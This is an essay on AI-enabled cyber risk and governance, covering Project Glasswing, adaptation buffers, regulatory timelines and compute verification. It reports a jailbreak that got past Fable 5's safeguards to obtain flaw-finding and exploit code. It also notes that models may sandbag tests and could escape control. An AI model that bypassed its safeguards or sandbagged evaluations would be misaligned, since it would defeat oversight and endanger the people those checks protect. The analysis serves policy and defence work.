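Releasing a patch can increase the risk to people who are slow to install it, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a patch gives an attacker "a complete blueprint to immediately create an exploit". An AI model that does this quickly shortens the time defenders have to install the patch.

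A criminal group only needs a working tool on its own machines, while a hospital may have to test a repair on old equipment, find a time when it can switch the equipment off, and repeat the process for hundreds of devices, all while doing its other work.

### Who pays for protection

Nielsen argues that markets produce safety well when unsafe products harm customers quickly and visibly. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and three of them crashed in its first year. The Comet never really recovered, and rival manufacturers soon learned to make safer aircraft. Companies have much less reason to prevent harm that comes slowly, is hard to measure or falls on people other than their customers.

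Economists call something a *public good* if people benefit from it whether or not they have paid. Disease monitoring is an example, because when one country detects an outbreak early, its neighbours are safer too. Each country is therefore tempted to let another pay. Open-source software, which anyone may inspect and use, has a similar problem. Large companies rely on it, but it is often maintained by volunteers, who may have to fix its flaws in their spare time.

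Jackson gives a reason to expect more demand for protection. He points out that countries and companies gain from AI over many years, and that accidents and attacks reduce the gain. One that adopts advanced AI later but suffers fewer losses could overtake one that had it first. This gives them a selfish reason to protect themselves, but a weaker one to protect others.

### Which technologies to favour

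Governments and donors can pay for protection that the market does not supply, but they must first decide what counts as protection. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues develop Bostrom's idea of differential technological development into a guide for policy, separating technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. *Safety technologies* make a risky technology less harmful, for example by training an AI model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. *Defensive technologies*, such as vaccines, protect people without changing the risky technology. *Substitute technologies* provide much the same benefit with less risk, as wind turbines do when they replace coal plants. Substitutes have an advantage over the others because people may buy them for their own sake, which helps cover the cost and get them installed.

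Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach called "d/acc" in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, among other things. He wants inventors and funders to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, including tools against pandemics, cyberattacks and disinformation. He prefers this to letting a central authority decide who may build what, because people who can defend themselves have less need for a powerful protector.

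Both proposals require somebody to distinguish defence from attack. Nielsen's doubts about missile shields and vaccines apply to other technologies too. A nuclear force that can survive a first strike and retaliate is a means of mass destruction, but its purpose may be to deter attack. Bostrom listed some forms of geoengineering, or deliberate changes to the climate, among the technologies to avoid, while others see geoengineering as protection against global warming. A program that searches code for flaws can help people repair them or exploit them.

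Bostrom gave a partial answer in the 2002 paper. He wrote that a technology that helps attack and defence equally does not improve security by itself, but does if responsible countries have it first. A weakness in this answer is that every government is likely to consider itself responsible. The same reasoning works better for software. If defenders use a flaw-finding tool first and repair what they find, attackers who get the tool later will find fewer flaws.

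Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, offer some historical support in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). For years anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws at a scale no human can match. Attackers could use these programs too, but the programs became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Nielsen agrees that some current technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, are clearly protective, but his doubts are mostly about predicting the long-run effects of new ones.

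### Giving defenders a dangerous model first

In 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with a technology that attackers can also use. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview, said it would not release the model to the public, and set up Project Glasswing to give more than 40 organisations access. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

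Outside tests supported Anthropic's view that the model was dangerous. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. It completed one of them, a 32-step attack on a network, in 3 of 10 attempts. Success in a simulation does not establish that the model could do the same against a well-defended company, but an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a high success rate.

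The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in about a month, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 while preparing one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

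Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By the model's own estimate, it found 6,202 serious flaws. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 75. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair. But several maintainers said they had too much work, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

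Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes how the company responded in June by bringing in more defenders and gradually shifting its support from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the fixes.

By November the figures were in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and only 217 repairs. In the eight weeks to 2 November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 repairs.

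Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found that VulnCheck's reading was partly unfair. The figure of 217 covers only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, but maintainers have published repairs for 629. Most of the 37,966 findings are unconfirmed, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087 to maintainers. Maintainers had therefore repaired about one in eight of the reported flaws.

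One in eight is well below the half that defenders need in the modified version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The comparison is rough because some reports do not describe a real danger. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to decide on the rest. Checking a mistaken report still takes time away from repairs.

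Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security product based on a less capable model, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says the difference is largely because a company can change its own code directly, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The public record leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make privately, so Glasswing may have achieved a good deal more than the record shows.

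VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is some evidence against the worst fears, but the catalogue omits flaws that are still secret, and criminals did not have the model when the project began. Everybody in this dispute has a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the model, VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen runs a smaller AI scanner whose record he compares favourably with Anthropic's.

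The head start was short. By the end of May, less than two months after the launch, Anthropic was saying it intended to release Mythos in the coming weeks. It had earlier made general release conditional on much stronger safeguards, because no company then had any that could reliably prevent misuse of such a model.

OpenAI also restricted access when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It said only a small group of testers would have the model's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Unlike withholding the whole model, this approach gives the public the model's other benefits immediately, but it depends on the refusals working and on nobody stealing the model.

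### The adaptation buffer

Restricted release delays a capability's spread but does not prevent it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that society should use this time to prepare, because it is unrealistic to keep the capability from criminals and terrorists indefinitely.

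Toner's reason is that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. The best model at a given time may need an enormous computing centre, but a couple of years later an equally capable model may run on a powerful home computer. She compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

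The buffer's length depends largely on *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot withdraw them, and users can remove their safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan say the most advanced models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available. Toner gives a wider range of months or years. The longer estimates may still be right for a particular capability, since a model can match the leading models on general tests and still be worse at hacking.

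DeepSeek took four months to follow OpenAI's o1, so four months is a reasonable figure for comparison. If a flaw takes two weeks to repair, and researchers then wait the conventional 45 days or so before publishing the details so that users can install the repair, the whole process takes about two months. But this assumes that somebody has already found and confirmed the flaw, that a programmer is free to repair it, and that users install the repair promptly. Seven months into Glasswing, maintainers had not repaired most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Four months may be enough for a company like Mozilla, but probably not for a hospital that depends on neglected software.

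Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep advanced models private for longer before anyone releases an open equivalent, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts before they arrive. She would use the time for much more than AI-based defence, including training power and water system operators and planning how to recover from a large attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a necessary complement to limits on what AI systems can do.

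Toner acknowledges that this may not always work. Somebody might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several new threats might also arrive at once. She limits the argument to misuse because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

### Biology, where repairs take longer

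Programmers can fix a software flaw in days, and a company can send the fix to millions of machines over the internet. Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the next eleven months. In December, Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech. At the end of 2021, most people in low-income countries had still not had a dose.

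This was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but it would still be too slow if the buffer were only a few months. Toner therefore suggests work that does not depend on knowing the virus. Before any attack, governments can fund antiviral drugs that act against many viruses, build spare vaccine factories, stockpile protective equipment and monitor for outbreaks.

Attackers also have a harder time in biology than in computing. Even with instructions for making a weapon, they have to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master techniques that are hard to learn from text. Each of these steps gives defenders a chance to intervene. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus, even if the customer had help from an AI model.

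But an attacker can get around screening by finding one supplier that does not check. President Biden's 2023 order on AI provided for rules requiring laboratories with federal research funding to buy from companies that screened. The requirement did not cover privately funded buyers, or suppliers and customers in other countries. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Biology offers an example of early warning. When OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in 2025, it reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner argues that the buffer for this capability had therefore already begun, and that defenders should start work without waiting for proof that a novice had succeeded.

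### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will spread over decades as electricity's did. Before a new capability can change the economy, companies have to turn it into products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, which takes time. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, society has longer to adapt than the pace of AI research suggests.

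The economic evidence they cite in 2026 fits this view. Growth is about average, US unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Companies are also adopting AI agents gradually. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of companies already using AI said they used agents at least moderately.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not extend the argument to attacks, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case for optimism about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance and on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They admit that early internet worms completely upset the balance for a time, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

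Slow adoption may make the problem worse, because it delays defenders more than attackers. Only one in five companies in the Deloitte survey said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents, so some are adopting the agents before they have the controls in place. The open-source repairs in Glasswing are also slow, because they depend on people's working hours and existing procedures.

How far earlier experience applies depends partly on how much the new models differ from earlier tools. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether AI needs exceptional measures when society has already adapted to programs that find flaws far better than people do. But Mythos Preview also built a working method for forging security certificates, which would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website, and it completed the simulated attacks. Work that once required a skilled attacker may soon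 require only access to a model, which would let more people attack poorly defended targets.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose investing in resilience, for example by testing hospitals' systems with AI and paying researchers who report flaws. They think this would cost far less than trying to keep AI capabilities from spreading. But it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and local bodies to act on warnings, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American federal government is bad at all of this. Restrictions on a few AI companies tempt politicians partly because the president can impose them alone.

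## Why laws and regulators take years

Before a law protects anybody from a dangerous capability, somebody has to recognise the harm, gather evidence of it and persuade legislators to spend time on it. The legislators then have to draft and pass a bill. Engineers write the technical standards for how companies should comply, an agency hires people who can check compliance, and the agency eventually uses its powers for the first time. Some of the delay is waste, but some comes from procedures that protect people against bad law.

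### From harm to enforcement

Governments are slow to recognise a danger when companies hold the evidence. A developer whose model breaks into another firm's computers may know before any official does, and may prefer to keep quiet. Once the incident becomes known, officials still have to work out what caused it and how likely it is to happen again. They have no statistics on a catastrophe that has never happened, so they rely on tests, near misses and expert judgement, all of which a sceptic can dispute.

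The problem then has to compete with others for legislators' attention, which a disaster usually gets faster than a forecast. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Republicans called AI a priority during their two years in control of Congress but focused mostly on supporting innovation.

Drafting and passing a bill can take years even when both parties want one. In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. As Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), a single bill of that scope would have gone to as many as eight committees, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills. The science committee approved its share in July, but none of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September,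 and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

Committees guard their jurisdiction, which wastes time, but they also put a bill in front of people who know the subject. Requiring two chambers and a president to agree stops a narrow or temporary majority from rewriting the law. Congress can move much faster after a shock. It passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many members had barely had time to read it.

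An American agency that wants to fill in the details of a law usually has to publish its proposed rules, invite comments and answer the important ones, which often takes a year or more. But a hospital or a small software company may notice a consequence the drafters missed, and judges can strike down a rule the agency cannot justify. Transition periods are also deliberate, since punishing companies for breaking a rule before they had time to comply would be unfair.

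Other delays protect nobody. If a law requires "appropriate" cybersecurity and the standards body is two years late in explaining what that means, companies don't know what to build and inspectors don't know what to check. Agencies also compete with AI companies for the same few experts but pay far less. A new agency may be reluctant to use its powers because losing its first big court case could weaken it for years.

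### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has been through nearly all of these stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021.

| Event | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 19 |
| Parliament and member states reach a deal | December 2023 | 32 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on a few uses of AI apply | February 2025 | 45 |
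| Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for most high-risk uses apply | December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | August 2028 | 87 |

"High-risk" uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety components of machines. The duties for these uses were originally due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. The standards bodies missed their deadlines, and in 2026 the EU postponed the duties to the dates in the table. The whole process will therefore take about seven years for high-risk uses.

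Lorna Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, argues that slow democratic deliberation often reveals risks that a hurried government would miss, citing the AI Act as an example. The Act's history partly supports her. The Commission's first draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, which works for a program that ranks job applicants but not for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, so the negotiators could add rules for such models. A law passed within a year of the proposal would have lacked those rules.

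The early start also helped, even though the first draft was partly wrong. If the Commission had started after ChatGPT's release and taken just as long over every stage, it would have gained its powers over general-purpose models in early 2028.

At METR's older rate, the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months. It would double nine times, growing about 500-fold, in the 63 months between the proposal and those powers. The danger need not grow in proportion, because most long tasks are harmless. The danger of a particular kind of attack might hardly change for years and then rise sharply when a model can carry out every step.

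A law can cover new abilities without being rewritten at every doubling. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those from abilities that nobody had thought of in 2021. Companies also had to start complying a year before the Commission could fine them. There is still good reason to keep the details of today's models out of a law, since those models will probably be obsolete before anyone enforces it.

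### American law at the end of 2026

In the United States, the states legislated first. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. All three laws mainly require transparency from developers of the most advanced AI models, who must disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

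California was quick by legislative standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The law took effect three months after that. But SB 53 gives agencies much less to do than the AI Act does. State officials receive reports and can seek fines, but they don't approve models or block their release.

There is no comparable federal law, and one obstacle has been *preemption*, the power of Congress to override state law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the draft by Obernolte and Trahan as the third attempt in Congress to override state AI laws. The first was a ten-year moratorium on those laws, which the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. The second, attached to a defence bill, also failed.

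The third attempt offered federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check them every six months. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. States would lose the power to regulate how companies build models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them.

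Hendrix reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that critics of the preemption clause included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions. Hendrix also cites lawyers who think the draft borrowed from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If they are right, the states saved Congress some drafting work, even though their laws became the main subject of the dispute.

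The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the co-sponsors. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and they vary with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

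Then the Democrats won the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. It also relays a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

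Any bill that Congress has not passed by the time new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. The new majority will be large but unable to legislate alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry. Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI legislation. Some wanted a special committee, but several incoming committee leaders reportedly lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

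As of early December, AP found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain or whether it should override state law. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and states were pressuring Congress.

### The White House Accord

A voluntary agreement can skip most of these stages. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the process.

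The first deadlines were agreed on 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will keep their models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways, all by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

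If the companies keep to these dates, they will have external auditors about three months after signing. A legislature is unlikely to act that quickly. But the accord is not a law, and it sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor, and the companies will meet to develop standards together. Two companies could pass their audits with very different tests.

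The accord may still be useful. Auditors who start work in January will learn which records they need and which tests are worthless, and Congress could use those lessons to write a law. But politicians could also treat the companies' promises as a reason to put off legislation.

### Eighteen days in June

Governments can also act quickly under existing laws. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

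Three days later, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for every customer. It later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

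The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. According to the company, the government did not set out its evidence in the order, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge.

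The Commerce Department claimed two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority.

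On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of approved American organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, referring to a new evaluation of the risk of the models being diverted. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

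The department could act within days because Congress had passed the statute it used eight years earlier. However, the statute was a poor fit for this problem. A jailbreak is useful to criminals of any nationality, but the order as written would have let an American criminal keep using the model. In practice, it also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws.

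The order was also hard to separate from politics. The Defense Department had earlier declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). That does not prove that the June order was retaliation. But a government that can switch off a company's main product without publishing its reasons could use the power for other purposes, and the company would struggle to prove it.

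OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request in the same month. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

### Should legislators wait for evidence?

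In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends the decision not to push for strict rules earlier. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but not exactly how these risks would appear or how to test for them. He thought a law written then would probably have imposed pointless work on companies and missed the most important dangers.

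His evidence comes from Anthropic's safety policy. He says that when the company sets fixed requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Laws are much harder to amend than a company's policy. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, so that legislators could later use the resulting evidence to write precise rules.

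Amodei thinks the time has come for binding rules modelled on those for aviation. He regards the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026, as proof that the risks are real. He concedes that policymakers' early steps may be "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

His critics could say that this was predictable. Anyone who waits for clear evidence before starting on a law accepts that the danger will arrive first, and that the exposure window will last at least as long as legislating takes. If Congress had started in April 2026 and taken as long as the EU, an American agency would get its powers in July 2031. Even at five times that speed, Congress would need about a year, while DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in only four months. According to Saxena, the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo similarly argued that Congress had repeated its mistake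 with social media by waiting for documented harm.

Transparency laws address part of this complaint, because incident reports help people recognise a problem and gather evidence sooner, but they don't speed up the later stages. While waiting for the evidence, legislators could have drafted a stricter law, commissioned the standards and funded the agency, so that only a final vote remained when it arrived. Amodei says Anthropic did favour measures that would allow a fast reaction later, but in June 2026 the United States still had no federal agency with a clear power to block a dangerous model.

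Some objections to early rules have little to do with timing. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it. Amodei accepts a version of this argument for AI. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. This is a good argument against prescribing how engineers should build a model, but a weaker one against requiring a developer to test for a specific catastrophic ability, because the developer's customers don't have the relevant information either.

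Another objection is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry influences its regulator so much that the rules serve the industry. Large AI companies have experts whom officials need, and they can afford compliance costs that might ruin a smaller rival. Anthropic has published its own legislative proposal on testing and promised substantial money to support it. The proposal may be good, but legislators should want advice from people who don't sell AI models. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would reduce the danger to competition by exempting small developers.

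Waiting to regulate an industry doesn't prevent regulatory capture. The industry usually has more money, customers and friends in government ten years later, so it may find a late law easier to shape than an early one.

### Powers granted in advance

Legislators can reduce the delay by passing a law that gives an agency a power in advance and names the condition for using it. In the United States, for example, the attorney general has been able since 1984 to ban a new drug temporarily, without waiting for the full scientific review, if the drug poses an imminent hazard.

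The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test such a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amodei proposes a similar system for the United States, in which outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model that failed, but he would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

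Compute is easy to measure before a model is finished, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous the model will be. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed compute threshold will miss more and more dangerous models. It may also cover large models that no longer stand out.

If an agency can change the threshold, the legislature doesn't have to act each time. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure, subject to a veto by Parliament or the member states, and can also designate a model that falls below it. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 calculations and requires a state department to recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. This arrangement is weaker and slower, but it keeps the decision with elected politicians. Enow suggests a compromise in which elected representatives set broad limits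 and a standing body of experts makes technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review.

In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. An agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI is now more likely to lose in court, which gives Congress a reason to state new powers explicitly rather than delegate broadly.

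Licensed private auditors address the shortage of staff because they can hire faster than a government agency and offer salaries closer to those at AI companies. The government sets the standards, licenses firms to check compliance and inspects those firms, and the developers pay for the audits. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify the auditors and receive $300 million over three years.

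Accounting has relied on private auditors for generations, though depending on clients for fees can make auditors less willing to challenge them. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, earned even more from selling it consulting and other services, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Enron collapsed in December 2001. Within eight months, Congress had created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and restricted the other services those auditors could sell to their clients.

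Aviation regulation, Amodei's model for AI, has used both powers granted in advance and delegated checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft without a new law. It had delegated much of the work of certifying Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. It grounded the aircraft in March 2019, three days after a second crash and more than four months after the first. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had the legal power to act after the first crash, but it did not yet understand how dangerous the aircraft was.

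## What must be built before compliance can be checked

A regulator with the power to act still has to find out who is breaking the rules. An American agency can demand documents from an American company, send inspectors and question employees under oath. Neither American nor Chinese agencies can do this in the other country, so states that limit their own AI programmes will want a way to check on their rivals. Some methods are old, but many of the technical ones are still designs that nobody has tested against a state determined to evade them.

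### What an inspector has to find out

Suppose two states agree not to deploy any frontier model until it has passed tests for dangerous knowledge of biological weapons. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would begin with declarations. Each side reports which large computing clusters it has and what it uses them for, through technology that keeps the details secret. An inspector then has four questions to answer:

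- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Do the declared models, data and code comply with the rule?
- Are the declared clusters also doing undeclared work?
- Does anybody have an undeclared cluster?

A violator needs to deceive the inspector on only one of these, and will probably choose the one with the lowest risk of discovery. If the inspector would catch 95% of false reports about known clusters but only 20% of hidden clusters, the violator builds a hidden cluster and has an 80% chance of going undetected.

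Checking compliance is partly a scientific problem, because even an inspector who has the right model needs a test that measures what matters. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a developer may deliberately make a model perform below its real ability, or the model may do so itself. METR had trouble interpreting its results for GPT-5.6 Sol even without a hostile state involved.

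### Why inspectors would count chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. The chips are expensive and need a lot of electricity and cooling, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Fewer than 20 factories make leading AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart.

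Software is much harder to count, because a person can copy a finished model onto a few storage drives and leave the original in place. Baker and colleagues also considered electricity, but people use it for almost everything, so accounting for all of it would intrude on a lot of activity unrelated to AI.

Counting chips leaves gaps, though. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. Running a finished model or training a small one for a narrow purpose takes far less computing power than training a large model, so an inspection system for large clusters could miss both.

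### Finding the chips

A *chip register* records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Owners update it whenever they sell or move a chip. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register in less than a year. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, but they would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold.

Koopmanschap and Barten illustrate how hard that would be with figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, it attributed 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with customs records and an intelligence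 service should do better.

A chip could also report its own location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. The length of the delay would set a maximum distance between the chip and each server. This gives only a rough position, and it fails if the secret key that identifies the chip is exposed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take two to four years to introduce.

Satellites can detect the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof and the heat it gives off. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Power grid records can also point to a suspicious building. Neither method shows what is inside, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that there were already about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. In 2024, more than 80% of data centres'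 electricity went to work other than AI. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret buildings.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, compare them with the register, and install cameras to check that nobody adds, removes or alters any. This would take under a year to arrange if both governments wanted it. Counting chips does not reveal what they are computing, but inspectors could answer many questions about that by reading the code, and Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access can often replace tools that do not exist yet. However, code and finished models are among the things a state would least want a rival's inspectors to see.

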